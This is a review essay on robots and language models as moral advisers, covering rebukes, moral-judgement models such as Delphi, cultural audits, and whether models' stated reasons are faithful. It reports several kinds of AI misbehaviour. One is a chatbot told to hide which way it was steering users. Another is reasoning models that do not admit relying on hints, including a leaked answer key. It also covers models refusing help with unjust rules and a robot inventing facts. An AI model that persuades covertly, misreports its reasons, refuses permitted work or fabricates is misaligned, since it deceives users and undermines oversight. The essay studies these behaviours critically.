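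After a personal attack, teams became more aware of a conflict if the robot spoke up, although Jung and colleagues had expected it to calm things down. When the robot did not speak up, people tended to carry on as though nothing had happened. The researchers argue that this awareness can help a team, because people cannot settle a conflict while pretending it doesn't exist. That is plausible for colleagues who will work together for months, but strangers who will part in half an hour may be better off ignoring the conflict.

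*Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), by Winkle, Melsión and colleagues, considers cases where people abuse the robot itself. It responds to a UNESCO report, *I'd Blush if I Could*, named after a reply that Apple's Siri used to give to sexual insults. The report argued that female-voiced assistants that tolerate abuse reinforce the idea that women should tolerate it too.

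Winkle and colleagues showed Swedish schoolchildren videos of a female-presenting robot that encourages girls to study robotics. A young man responds with sexist abuse. Depending on the video, the robot refuses to engage, argues back with a reason, or insults him. Girls found the robot more credible when it gave a reason, and the researchers found signs of reduced gender bias among boys. They report that the results depended in complicated ways on the gender of the robot, the speaker and the viewer.

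In 2022, Winkle and other colleagues published *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, which extended the work to Sweden, Japan and the United States. They again found that a robot could gain credibility by breaking the convention that female-sounding machines answer abuse politely. The result matters because people in different countries might have disagreed about whether a machine, or a woman, should talk back.

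The viewers in these studies were bystanders, and nobody measured whether a rebuke would make the man in the video, or anyone like him, reconsider. But a rebuke can be worthwhile even if the offender ignores it. If a robot says nothing while someone insults a girl who wants to be an engineer, she may conclude that nobody present minds. If it objects and gives a reason, it tells her that the insult was wrong and why. As with refusals, the robot has to match the harshness of its reply to the offence, or onlookers will side with the person it is rebuking.

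### Does a robot have the standing to blame?

*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) uses Confucian ethics to defend robots that openly blame people. In the Confucian view, people learn to be good by living out their roles among others, and another person's words often prompt them to examine their own conduct. A teammate who watches you cheat and says nothing has therefore failed both you and the person you cheated.

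According to Wen and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues apply this to robots in two ways. First, robots already influence the people around them, so designers should make that influence help people develop their virtues. Second, a robot that serves as a teammate can have a duty, as part of that role, to care about its teammates' moral development.

The main objection is that a robot lacks the standing to blame anyone. Philosophers use "standing" for whatever entitles a particular person to blame another, apart from whether the blame is accurate. Someone who cheats on their taxes has little standing to condemn another tax cheat, and a stranger on a train has little standing to criticise how you treat your brother. In both cases the natural reply is "Who are you to tell me that?", which the person being blamed can say without denying that they did wrong.

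That reply is hard for a robot to answer, partly because a robot has never been tempted by 90 cents. People who blame each other can also be blamed, feel guilty and make amends, but a robot takes no such risk. If it says that it is disappointed in you, the sentence is false unless it can be disappointed.

Giving a robot a role can answer part of this objection. A referee may send off a player without being a better person than the player, because the game gives referees that authority. A hospital could likewise give a robot the job of reminding staff to wash their hands, which would give it standing to remind a surgeon. But people have to assign the role and accept it. A robot cannot gain authority over someone by announcing that it is their teammate. A referee can also enforce a rule without expressing the resentment that many philosophers consider central to blame.

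This suggests that a robot should rebuke people modestly. It can say "That remark breaks the rule this team agreed on" and give the reason for the rule, since both can be true whatever the robot is. It should leave out "I'm ashamed of you", because it may not be able to feel shame. An argument is just as strong when a machine makes it, and girls thought best of the robot in Winkle's videos when it gave one.

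Kim's finding about reactance is a warning to designers who might try to give a robot standing by presenting it as a moral being. That presentation did not reduce cheating, and the people who saw the most moral capacity in the robot cheated most.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

The chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues is evidence that machines can influence people's morals, even though robots' advice has sometimes failed. The chatbot changed people's ratings of immoral acts, and the change was still there after two weeks.

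The 53 participants, mostly students in Hong Kong, discussed four cases with the persuasive chatbot for five minutes each. In one, a judge takes on the trial of a friend. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants spoke, and the chatbot answered in writing.

Teng and colleagues published the chatbot's instructions, which required it to describe the case neutrally, ask why the person had rated it as they did, offer a comparison or a new consideration, and end every turn with a question. If the person had judged the act harshly, the chatbot raised excuses, such as pressure on the offender or the chance of putting things right. If the person had been lenient, it raised foreseeable harm, the duties of the offender's role, and better things the offender could have done. It was also told never to reveal which way it was pushing.

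When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell by about half a point on the nine-point scale. Arguments for strictness had more effect. Among the 26 people with data on those arguments, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 straight after the conversation, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of how much the offender deserved punishment changed much less consistently. People who had come to see an act as less wrong did not want to punish it significantly less.

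Some of the paper's claims about lasting change are too strong. Its abstract says that the effects grew during the two weeks, but ratings at the end did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation. Participants also rated comparison cases that they did not discuss. Where they had rated these above the midpoint, their ratings had also drifted down by the follow-up, while ratings of the discussed cases stayed about where they were after the conversation. The gap between discussed and undiscussed cases therefore narrowed, at least for leniency, so the chatbot accounts for less of the change at two weeks than of the change on the day.

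Participants in the comparison conversations talked about things like whether they preferred cats or dogs, so nobody discussed a moral case with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them. The persuasive chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, so some of its effect could come from spending five minutes thinking about a case, which may make anyone less sure of an extreme view. Wen's experiment gives this explanation some support, because writing about a reminder helped and the reminder's wording did not.

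Even so, the chatbot changed something, and one sentence from a robot did not. The obvious difference is that people spent more time with the chatbot. The chatbot also gave them considerations they might not have thought of. Someone who condemns the teacher might learn something from hearing that he had 50 pupils and no help, whereas a person rolling a die already knows that cheating is morally wrong.

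The two kinds of experiment also had different stakes, since participants lost nothing by changing their rating of a judge they would never meet but lost 60 cents by reporting a two instead of a five. Many people who sincerely think cheating is wrong still cheat a little, so a machine could change their opinions without changing what they do. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real decisions.

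The purpose of the robot's advice was also explicit, so people could resist it, but few of the chatbot's users seem to have noticed that it was steering them.

Distrust of machines seems a weaker explanation. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies, with over 2,600 participants, in which people said they trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, especially when the AI gave utilitarian advice, which judges actions by their overall consequences. But Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that people who rated human advisers as more trustworthy were just as persuaded by language models in everyday dilemmas. People who say they distrust AI may still be persuaded by its moral advice when it comes with reasons.

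A fair comparison would test the two methods in the same experiment. Before the dice game, a robot could say its one sentence to some people and spend five minutes with others, asking who loses when someone lies and what they would think of a friend who lied. A third group could have the same conversation with a person. The robot would have to say at the start that it hoped people would report honestly, because they can argue with advice only if they know they are getting it. Saying so might provoke the reactance that the chatbot avoided by hiding its aim.

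## Robots that answer moral questions with a language model

The shopping robot can discuss only the two rules its designers gave it. It could not answer someone who asked whether to report a friend who drives after drinking, or whether it is rude to leave a wedding early. A robot that gets its words from a large language model can discuss both questions, even though nobody gave it a rule about weddings, because the model learned from a huge amount of text in which people praise, blame and advise one another.

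Such a robot can also be much simpler. A speech recogniser turns the person's speech into text, and the robot sends this to the model with the conversation so far and instructions, such as what role to play and how long its answers should be. The model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. DIARC checks for forbidden actions before it agrees to anything, but a language-model robot has no such step unless its designers add one. It also has no list of norms that an owner could read to predict what it will say, and it is disputed whether the robot can state its real reasons.

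Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 250 papers which found that replacing a robot's older components for speech, intention and perception with language models gives the robot more knowledge and better reasoning. The survey also found that this makes bias worse, increases the risk of leaking private data and requires more computing.

An early example is Alfie, a robotic head that Turan and Rothkopf describe in *Alfie* (2020). It answers moral questions using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A user who disagrees with an answer can offer a different one, and Alfie learns from it.

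### Delphi

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained the language model Delphi to predict people's moral judgments. It takes a short description or question and returns a brief verdict, such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent Delphi's online demonstration more than four million queries.

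Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the fullest account of how they built it.

1. They started with T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.
2. They used a version of T5 with extra training on common-sense questions. To judge whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, a model needs to know what electricity does.
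3. They trained this version on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. About 1.5 million came from a single earlier dataset. The people who made the judgments were mostly educated white Americans doing small paid tasks online.

Delphi can take account of details that would be tedious to write into rules. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations that added details like these to simple actions. Whenever a detail made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's judgment moved in the same direction. It also matched the size of the change 74.5% of the time.

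Delphi gave the same verdict as the crowdworkers on 92.8% of the Norm Bank judgments it had not seen in training. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, matched them on 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching.

The gap is probably less impressive than it looks. Delphi had trained on other judgments from the same collection, while GPT-4 was given no examples of how the crowdworkers labeled things. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers showed it some examples, which put it ahead of GPT-4. Delphi itself reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples, and much of what it learned from the rest may have been specific to this collection. The comparison also includes no model newer than GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether current models still need such training. Every score measures agreement with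 the crowdworkers, who may be wrong.

### Where Delphi goes wrong

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% of them. Its rejection rate was highest, at 6.07%, for groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. It rejected no statements about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

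When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the error rate fell to 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues infer that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. Delphi may also have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, since homeless people often cannot exercise their rights. Olson and Forbus's program avoids that confusion by storing what people do separately from what they are allowed to do.

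Delphi's answers about other cultures vary in accuracy. It correctly labels a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it also labels eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Nautilus reported that Delphi was also inconsistent across religions, rating it okay to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to tell a Muslim the same thing.

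Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely make. A pleasant-sounding purpose can mislead it, as in the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they collected questions that Delphi had got wrong in the public demonstration, paid people to judge them, and trained it again on those judgments. This cut its error rate on the human-rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%.

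The other remedy is a hybrid system that brings back written rules. It takes as input a description such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good".

1. It splits the description into parts ("mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good") and rewords the whole.
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and each part, and adds verdicts from ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill".
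3. It works out which of these verdicts support or contradict one another.
4. It looks for the overall judgment that conflicts with as few of them as possible.

In this example, Delphi's verdict on achieving a greater good is favorable, but the verdicts against killing outnumber it. A person can read the intermediate verdicts and find the one that caused a mistake, which is impossible with Delphi alone. However, somebody has to choose the ten rules, and Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on examples partly to reduce their own influence on its values.

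A robot could also use a model like Delphi to check another model's words before saying them. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with written stories, using Delphi to pick the most considerate of several candidate sentences. Human raters scored the resulting stories higher on qualities such as care and fairness, and the writing was no worse. This would restore the missing check on what a robot says, but the check would be only as reliable as Delphi's judgments.

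### Questioning Delphi face to face

In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, Momen, De Visser and colleagues (2023) had participants question Delphi, a language model that answers moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. All participants had to find out whether the agent was morally competent and could be trusted. The paper's subtitle describes the system as "GPT-3 enabled", but Delphi's makers built it on T5.

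Participants rated Delphi highly for moral competence, morality and trustworthiness, both with and without a face. They also found it lacking because it couldn't justify its judgments, and they had little intention of relying on such an agent in future. The team reported the same findings in 2026.

People can call an adviser trustworthy and still not want its advice. When they test an adviser, they are likely to ask about things they already have a view on, such as stealing or lying to a friend, and they will rate it as competent if it agrees with them. But they would need advice on questions where they are unsure. A bare "it's wrong" is of little use there, because they cannot tell whether the adviser has noticed what makes the case difficult.

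The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* describes research in which participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still expected to disagree with AI in the future. Knowledge at Wharton reports on a study of written ethical advice in which 72% of people asked beforehand said they would not prefer an AI's answer. Yet ethics experts who read AI answers without knowing their source thought highly of them.

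A robot using a current language model would at least remove the complaint about justifications, since these models readily give reasons and can answer follow-up questions. Justifications raised trust in the experiments on robots that break norms, so they might also make people more willing to rely on a robot adviser. Momen and colleagues' design would be a good way to test this, by comparing a robot that gives only verdicts with one that adds reasons. The questions should include some that participants find hard.

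### Whom should a robot help first?

Robots may also have to act on moral judgments, for example by deciding who gets help first. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested how four language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) make this choice. The tests used written scenarios and no physical robot.

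Language models answered nine scenarios set in care, education and public services. In one, a therapy robot in a care home can attend to three residents with dementia or to one, and whoever has to wait may suffer severe distress. In others, a robot chooses between a child and a grandparent who both need comforting, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need rehabilitation. Each model answered every scenario 100 times in each of four languages (English for the United States, Spanish for Mexico, Chinese for China and Japanese for Japan) and with each of four sets of instructions, and together the models made 57,600 choices.

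Ng and Kasneci compared these choices with the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people online decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in every country tended to spare the larger group, but the strength of this preference varied. The Moral Machine website rescales it like this:

score = (country's preference − weakest preference) / (strongest preference − weakest preference)

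The United States scores 0.68 for sparing more people, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. Japan's score of 0 marks the weakest preference of any country, but people there were still 37 percentage points more likely to spare the larger group than the smaller one.

If a model followed the same pattern in the care home, it would choose the three residents most often in English, then in Spanish, then in Chinese, and least often in Japanese. Ng and Kasneci compared the countries two at a time, which gives six pairs, and calculated

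match = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose a model chose the three residents 90% of the time in English, 80% in Spanish, 85% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese. Only Spanish and Chinese would be in the wrong order, so the match would be (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A model that always chose the three residents would have six ties and a match of 0, although most people in all four countries would probably agree with its choice. The measure shows whether a model adapts to the country, not whether its choices are good or popular.

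Across all the scenarios, the average match was only 0.086. Mistral Large did best with 0.315, and the other three models scored between −0.051 and 0.069. The models were especially rigid when choosing between a larger and a smaller group. They showed no sign of adapting to the country in 48% of these results, and GPT-4o showed none in 83% of its results.

### Chinese and Japanese

Ng and Kasneci report that the models were nearly twice as well calibrated in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. To count as well calibrated, a model's answers for a country had to be mostly in the right order compared with those for the other three countries, and had to favour the same side as the country's people do. The table uses Ng and Kasneci's counts to show these two criteria separately.

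| Language and country | Right order, same side as the population | Right order, opposite side | Right order in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 31% | 8% | 39% |
| Spanish, Mexico | 32% | 8% | 40% |
| Chinese, China | 19% | 18% | 37% |
| Japanese, Japan | 17% | 27% | 44% |

The gap that Ng and Kasneci describe appears in the first column but not in the last. The models did best in Japanese when judged by order alone. People in China and Japan have weaker preferences than people in the United States and Mexico for the larger group, the young and people of higher status. A model that adapts correctly will therefore favour these groups less in Chinese and Japanese, but the models often went too far and favoured the opposite groups.

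The first column also overstates the success in English and Spanish. In about two-thirds of those cases, the model chose the same option almost every time, and the languages came out in the right order because it chose that option less often in the others. The mismatch could still matter to people in Japan, because a robot that favours one resident over three would go against what most of them seem to prefer. But it looks more like an overcorrection than a lack of information about Japanese preferences.

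### What the instructions changed

The four sets of instructions built on one another, and only the last improved the match.

| Instructions | Match |
|---|---|
| The scenario alone | 0.05 |
| The country where the robot works added | 0.05 |
| A request to reason step by step added | −0.08 |
| Examples of local preferences added | 0.32 |

In the first version, the language was the only clue to the country. A model could hardly be expected to favour Mexican preferences in Spanish, which people also speak in Spain and Argentina. The second version removed this ambiguity, but the match did not improve. Asking for reasoning made the models less likely to give the same answer every time, but their new answers were often in the wrong order.

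The examples in the fourth version were statements about a country's people, such as that they often put the many first but sometimes give the few priority. Ng and Kasneci had written them to fit each country's Moral Machine scores, so the models were partly following a hint about the answers. They argue that the hint doesn't fully explain the results, because the effect was uneven. Compared with the scenario alone, the share of results in the right order rose from 31% to 81% for choices about status and from 33% to 63% for choices about age, but fell from 46% to 25% for choices about numbers. GPT-4o's match did not improve. The unevenness shows that the hint sometimes failed, but it isn't evidence that anything else caused the improvement where the hint worked.

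A care home could not easily use this method anyway, since it would have to know what local people prefer before telling the robot.

### What the audit can tell a care home

The most useful finding, which does not depend on the Moral Machine, is that the models differed widely in how they treated social status. When they chose between people of higher and lower status in American English, DeepSeek R1 picked the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90%. Two clinics could buy robots that were identical except for the model, and one robot would usually help a homeless patient first while the other would usually start with a chief executive. GPT-4o was inconsistent, mostly favouring the lower-status person in the rehabilitation scenario but the celebrity over the ordinary traveller when both needed a ticket rebooked.

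Developers have since replaced all four models, so these percentages do not describe what a robot bought today would do. A buyer would have to rerun the test, and do so again whenever the supplier updated the model. The test also had only one scenario for each combination of setting and type of choice, so GPT-4o's contradiction could be about rehabilitation and tickets more than about status. The larger, younger or higher-status option always came first, and a model might favour the first option. Ng and Kasneci tried to allow for this by lowering all the rates equally, but that can hardly change which country's rate is highest. Swapping the order of the options would have been a better check.

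A forced choice also leaves out most of what a robot could do by talking. In the care home, it could ask who was most distressed, call a nurse, or tell the one resident that it would be back in ten minutes. A model that always picks the three residents might do any of these if it had the chance. Even a model whose choices perfectly match Japanese preferences might be unable to explain its choice to the person left waiting.

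The majority's preferences are not a moral standard either. People in every country in the Moral Machine data tended to spare those of higher status, but a clinic should not treat a chief executive first for that reason. Ng and Kasneci agree that their comparison only describes preferences, and that a country's laws or people's rights may require something else. Local custom seems a better guide to how a robot should greet someone than to whose distress it should ignore.

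### Talking to a language-model robot in person

Live studies of language-model robots have so far not measured whether these conversations change people's moral views. For *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 39 people aged 20 to 73 talked with a language-model robot about the ethics of lying and about questions of disobedience and privacy based on Asimov's laws. The model was instructed to keep the conversation going with follow-up questions. This setup is very close to the experiment that research on moral conversation needs, but the study examined how a robot can tell when it is its turn to speak and did not test whether anyone's view of lying changed.

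In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a language-model robot made small talk with people while they worked together on a task. Some participants felt obliged to keep answering. One participant, who talked with the robot for ten turns, felt guilty because it "just kept asking questions". In a conversation about morality, the same pressure could keep people in an argument they wanted to leave. Teng's persuasive chatbot also ended every turn with a question, but its users could not see a robot waiting for them to reply.

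The small-talk robot also made things up. A participant asked whether it was the robot they saw when walking past a certain building, and it answered, "Yes, that's likely me." This answer was harmless, but a robot that agrees so easily might tell a care-home resident that the nurse has approved something. The researchers recommend warning participants that such a robot may mislead them, or at least telling them afterwards to check anything it said.

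The longest study of a robot's moral advice took place in a military course. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and assess threats. The assistant was a Furhat, a robotic head with a humanlike face, for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet considered an imaginary war and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would cause about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would cause about four million.

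The cadets first chose without advice. Their assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they made a third choice.

| Assistant | Changed after the first recommendation | Of those, changed again after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 of 21 (48%) | 10 of 10 |
| Robot | 20 of 41 (49%) | 18 of 20 |

The robot seems to have influenced the cadets as much as the person did, although with groups this small the true difference could be 25 percentage points in either direction. About half of the cadets who initially changed their minds later returned to their original choice. About a third of all the cadets ended with a choice that protected civilians more than their original one, and only one ended with a choice that protected them less.

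It is harder to say how much of this was due to the advice, because no group chose three times without advice, and some people change their answer simply because someone asks again. Every cadet also heard the two recommendations in the same order. The second may have looked stronger because it agreed with what most of them already thought. Some had never accepted the first, including one who wrote, "Civilians still should not die in military engagement."

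The cadets responded more to advice than the dice game players did, perhaps because they lost nothing by changing their answers and had known their assistant for three months. But the cadets received both recommendations in writing and could not question the robot about them. Nobody appears to have measured whether people's moral judgments change when they can argue with a language-model robot in person.

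## Whether a robot needs explicitly stored norms to give reasons

Researchers disagree about whether a robot must act on stored rules to give reasons that people can rely on. A robot that speaks through a language model can offer a moral reason for almost anything it does. The shopping robot can offer very few, but they all come from the rules and priorities that determined its actions.

### The argument for stored norms

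Briggs and colleagues defended stored norms in their 2021 review of robots that refuse orders. Their argument takes up only a few sentences and amounts to this:

1. To justify an action, a robot has to cite a principle.
2. The principle must be one that it used in deciding what to do.
3. A robot that never learned or represented a principle cannot truthfully cite it.
4. So a robot that has to justify its actions needs explicit representations of its principles.

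The third step was for robots that learn good behaviour by watching people or asking for guidance. Such a robot might learn to leave other people's mugs alone without storing any rule about ownership.

The review also advises designers against purely neural text generation wherever the accuracy or morality of the text matters, because people are so sensitive to how a robot phrases a refusal. This advice dates from the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Briggs and colleagues described such models as combining snippets of training text without regard to whether the result was accurate or moral. That description fits current models poorly, since developers train them further to follow instructions and avoid harm. But the review also objected that these systems do not explicitly model how a listener will interpret a sentence, and this still applies to most robots that simply read out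 a model's reply.

### Testing the steps

Current language models readily cite principles. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas and sorted more than 600 answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. These stages run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. Neural networks can therefore produce moral language, but the argument's first step is only about what a justification must contain.

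The second step is more debatable, because a justification can be sound even if the agent did not act on it. Suppose a robot keeps a knife out of a toddler's reach only because its map marks the nursery as a place where it may not carry tools. "A child could get hurt" is still a good reason for what it did, and that is enough for a parent who only wants to know whether the robot acted acceptably. But a parent who is about to leave the robot with the toddler in the garden needs to know the reason it acted on, because the nursery restriction will not protect the child there. So the second step holds when people use a justification to decide how far to trust the robot.

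The third step depends on what "represented" means. Delphi has no list of rules, yet its verdict on killing a bear changes with the reason for killing it. If a network's choices consistently depended on who owned the mug, it would be fair to say that the network had learned a norm about ownership, and the robot could cite that norm truthfully. The conclusion does not follow, because a truthful reason requires only that the principle affected the choice, which can happen without storing the principle separately. Storing a norm is not enough either, since a robot could have a list of norms that its planner never uses.

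*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes testing a model's stated reason by changing whatever the model called decisive and seeing whether its answer changes accordingly. If Pepper says it won't look in the wallet because the wallet belongs to the other student, a tester could say that it belongs to the person asking. If Pepper had no reason to doubt this and still refused, its stated reason would be at best incomplete.

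### Do models say what influenced them?

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 language models acknowledged what had changed their answers. All were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. When a model switched to the hinted option, another language model judged whether its chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

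| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

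The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Models admitted using a stolen answer more often than they admitted deferring to an expert or to their own past answer. This is a concern for robots, because people often pressure them by claiming authority or by saying "you agreed to this yesterday".

The percentages are rough. A second method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for the model DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues found 39% in 2025 with less explicit hints. When Young only reordered the options, 186 answers switched to the target, so some answers may have switched by chance, which could account for part of the low rate in the table's first row.

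A robot would normally speak only its final answer, which is less informative than its chain of thought. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the admission. The models may also just have been brief, since the instructions told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. A fairer test for a robot would be to ask it "Why?" afterwards.

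There is less evidence about moral choices. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared reasons that models gave before choosing with reasons they gave afterwards. The earlier reasons were much better predictors of how utilitarian a model's choices were. This is a correlation, but it suggests that asking a robot to justify a choice afterwards is a less reliable way to learn its reasons than asking beforehand.

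Kasat and colleagues found that reasons and choices broadly matched in most models, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also report that some models gave high-minded reasons for choices typical of a lower stage in Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which they call "moral decoupling". That finding is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man could steal a drug to save his wife, and people at any stage may favour either choice.

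According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which summarises several experiments, a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. In other cases, models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Deciding not to look in someone's wallet takes little reasoning, so a model could probably do it without writing any out. If so, the reasons it gives for simple moral choices may be less reliable than those for hard ones.

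### Criticising a rule and refusing anyway

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied the decision whether to help someone get around a rule, which robots may also face. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help. Most involved a rule with an obvious defect, either because whoever imposed it had no authority to do so, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason to break it. The rest involved sound rules, for comparison.

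The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the replies. Replies that offered sympathy or other options but not the requested help counted as refusals. The models refused 75.4% of the requests about defective rules and about 96% of those about sound rules, so they distinguished a little between the two. The danger of the information explains only some of the refusals about defective rules, because the models still refused 59.6% of these requests when they required no dangerous knowledge.

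The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed in 57.5% of their replies about defective rules. They did so in 56.5% of refusals and in about 61% of the replies that helped (the latter calculated from the published figures). Across all the models together, then, questioning the rule was only weakly related to helping. The link could be stronger within individual models.

About 43% of replies about defective rules questioned the rule and then refused. The share that recognised the rule as unjust and still refused is probably smaller, because the count includes replies that questioned the rule but ended up siding with it. GPT-5.4 also classified replies as questioning the rule more often than human reviewers did.

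Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are decoupled from their ability to reason about rules. However, a model can consistently criticise a rule and still refuse to help someone evade it. A housing officer might think a policy unjust but refuse to help a tenant evade it because the tenant could lose the flat. GPT-5.4 classified about 70% of the unhelpful replies as mentioning some separate harm, though the researchers suspect that this figure is too high. The problem arises when a model criticises the rule and gives no other reason for refusing. If a robot says only "That rule is unfair, but I can't help you", the listener doesn't learn why it refused.

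A robot with explicitly stored norms would refuse just as blindly. The robot that would not destroy a mug cannot consider whether its prohibition is a bad one. But its owner could find the prohibition and remove it, and such a precise change is harder to make in a language model. Grok-4, the most helpful model in the study, helped with 58% of the requests about defective rules, but also with a third of the requests about sound ones.

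### People make up reasons too

People's stated reasons are often unreliable as well. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and find reasons afterwards. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people no more with an argument than without one. The paper suggests that participants accepted the advice because it spared them a difficult choice, and then rationalised their decision.

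This is a good reply to the claim that a reason is worthless unless it caused the choice. Much of what people say about morality would fail that test but still helps them settle disputes and correct each other. Briggs and colleagues themselves call human moral reasoning frequently flawed.

A person who gives a reason is usually expected to stick to it. Someone who says she left a wallet alone because it wasn't hers will find it awkward to go through another one the next week, and her friends may remind her of what she said. A language-model robot, however, may begin its next conversation with no record of the reason it gave. If something influences its decisions but is missing from the reasons it gives, the same influence could affect thousands of robots that run on the same model. Unlike people, robots can also be designed so that their reasons are easier to check.

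### Separating the words from the norms

Several groups have tried to combine a language model's fluency with a separate store of norms. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses norms written in plain English. Its robot "constitutions" are lists of rules that a language model reads before judging an instruction. In one example, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model replies that this is a fire hazard, suggests turning off the stove first, and cites the rule about identifying and addressing hazards.

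With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched the benchmark's labels 84.3% of the time. Anyone can read a constitution and propose changes to it, but a neural network still applies the rules. It might have flagged the unattended stove without any rule and then cited one afterwards. Deleting the rule and asking again would help to show whether the rule affected the judgement.

Writing norms down seems to change what models do. Abrams and colleagues gave 12 models requests such as "hand me the mug" and asked which object the speaker meant. Someone serving drinks would want a clean mug, while someone washing up would want a dirty one. Average accuracy rose from about 44% to 70.5% when the researchers listed the relevant norms, and GPT-4.1's rose from 59.6% to 99.6%. Part of the improvement may have come from learning which answer the test counted as correct. In the human study behind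 the test, only 31% to 65% of answers, depending on the norm, picked the expected object alone.

Lorini (2024) argues in *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication* that a conversational agent needs formal logic as well as machine learning to reason about norms, including norms about talking. A ban on deception, for example, forbids the agent from making someone believe what it thinks is false. To follow the ban, the agent has to represent its own beliefs and predict what the listener will conclude. This would address the 2021 review's complaint about systems that don't account for how people interpret them, but Lorini proposes a line of research, not a finished system.

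A system can also use logic to check an explanation after a language model has written it. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), a model explains why it is wrong to read your sister's diary. The check shows that the argument lacks a premise, and the system can then refine the explanation. This produces better arguments, but a valid argument may not be the one that led to the decision.

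Soar makes the robot's decisions in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*. It also stores the robot's past experiences, which the robot could use to say what it had done. As of 2025, the team had done little to connect the language model to this particular agent.

### Following one rule through a hybrid system

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hybrid system in which software called a "safety chip" checks the plans of a robot controlled by a language model. For example, a person might tell the robot, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", and later ask for the pie.

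1. A language model finds the things that the rule mentions and matches them to names the system knows. In the paper's example, "fish" becomes `salmon` and "fridge" becomes `freezer`.
2. It translates the rest of the sentence into temporal logic and puts the names back in. The result is `¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)`, where U means "until".
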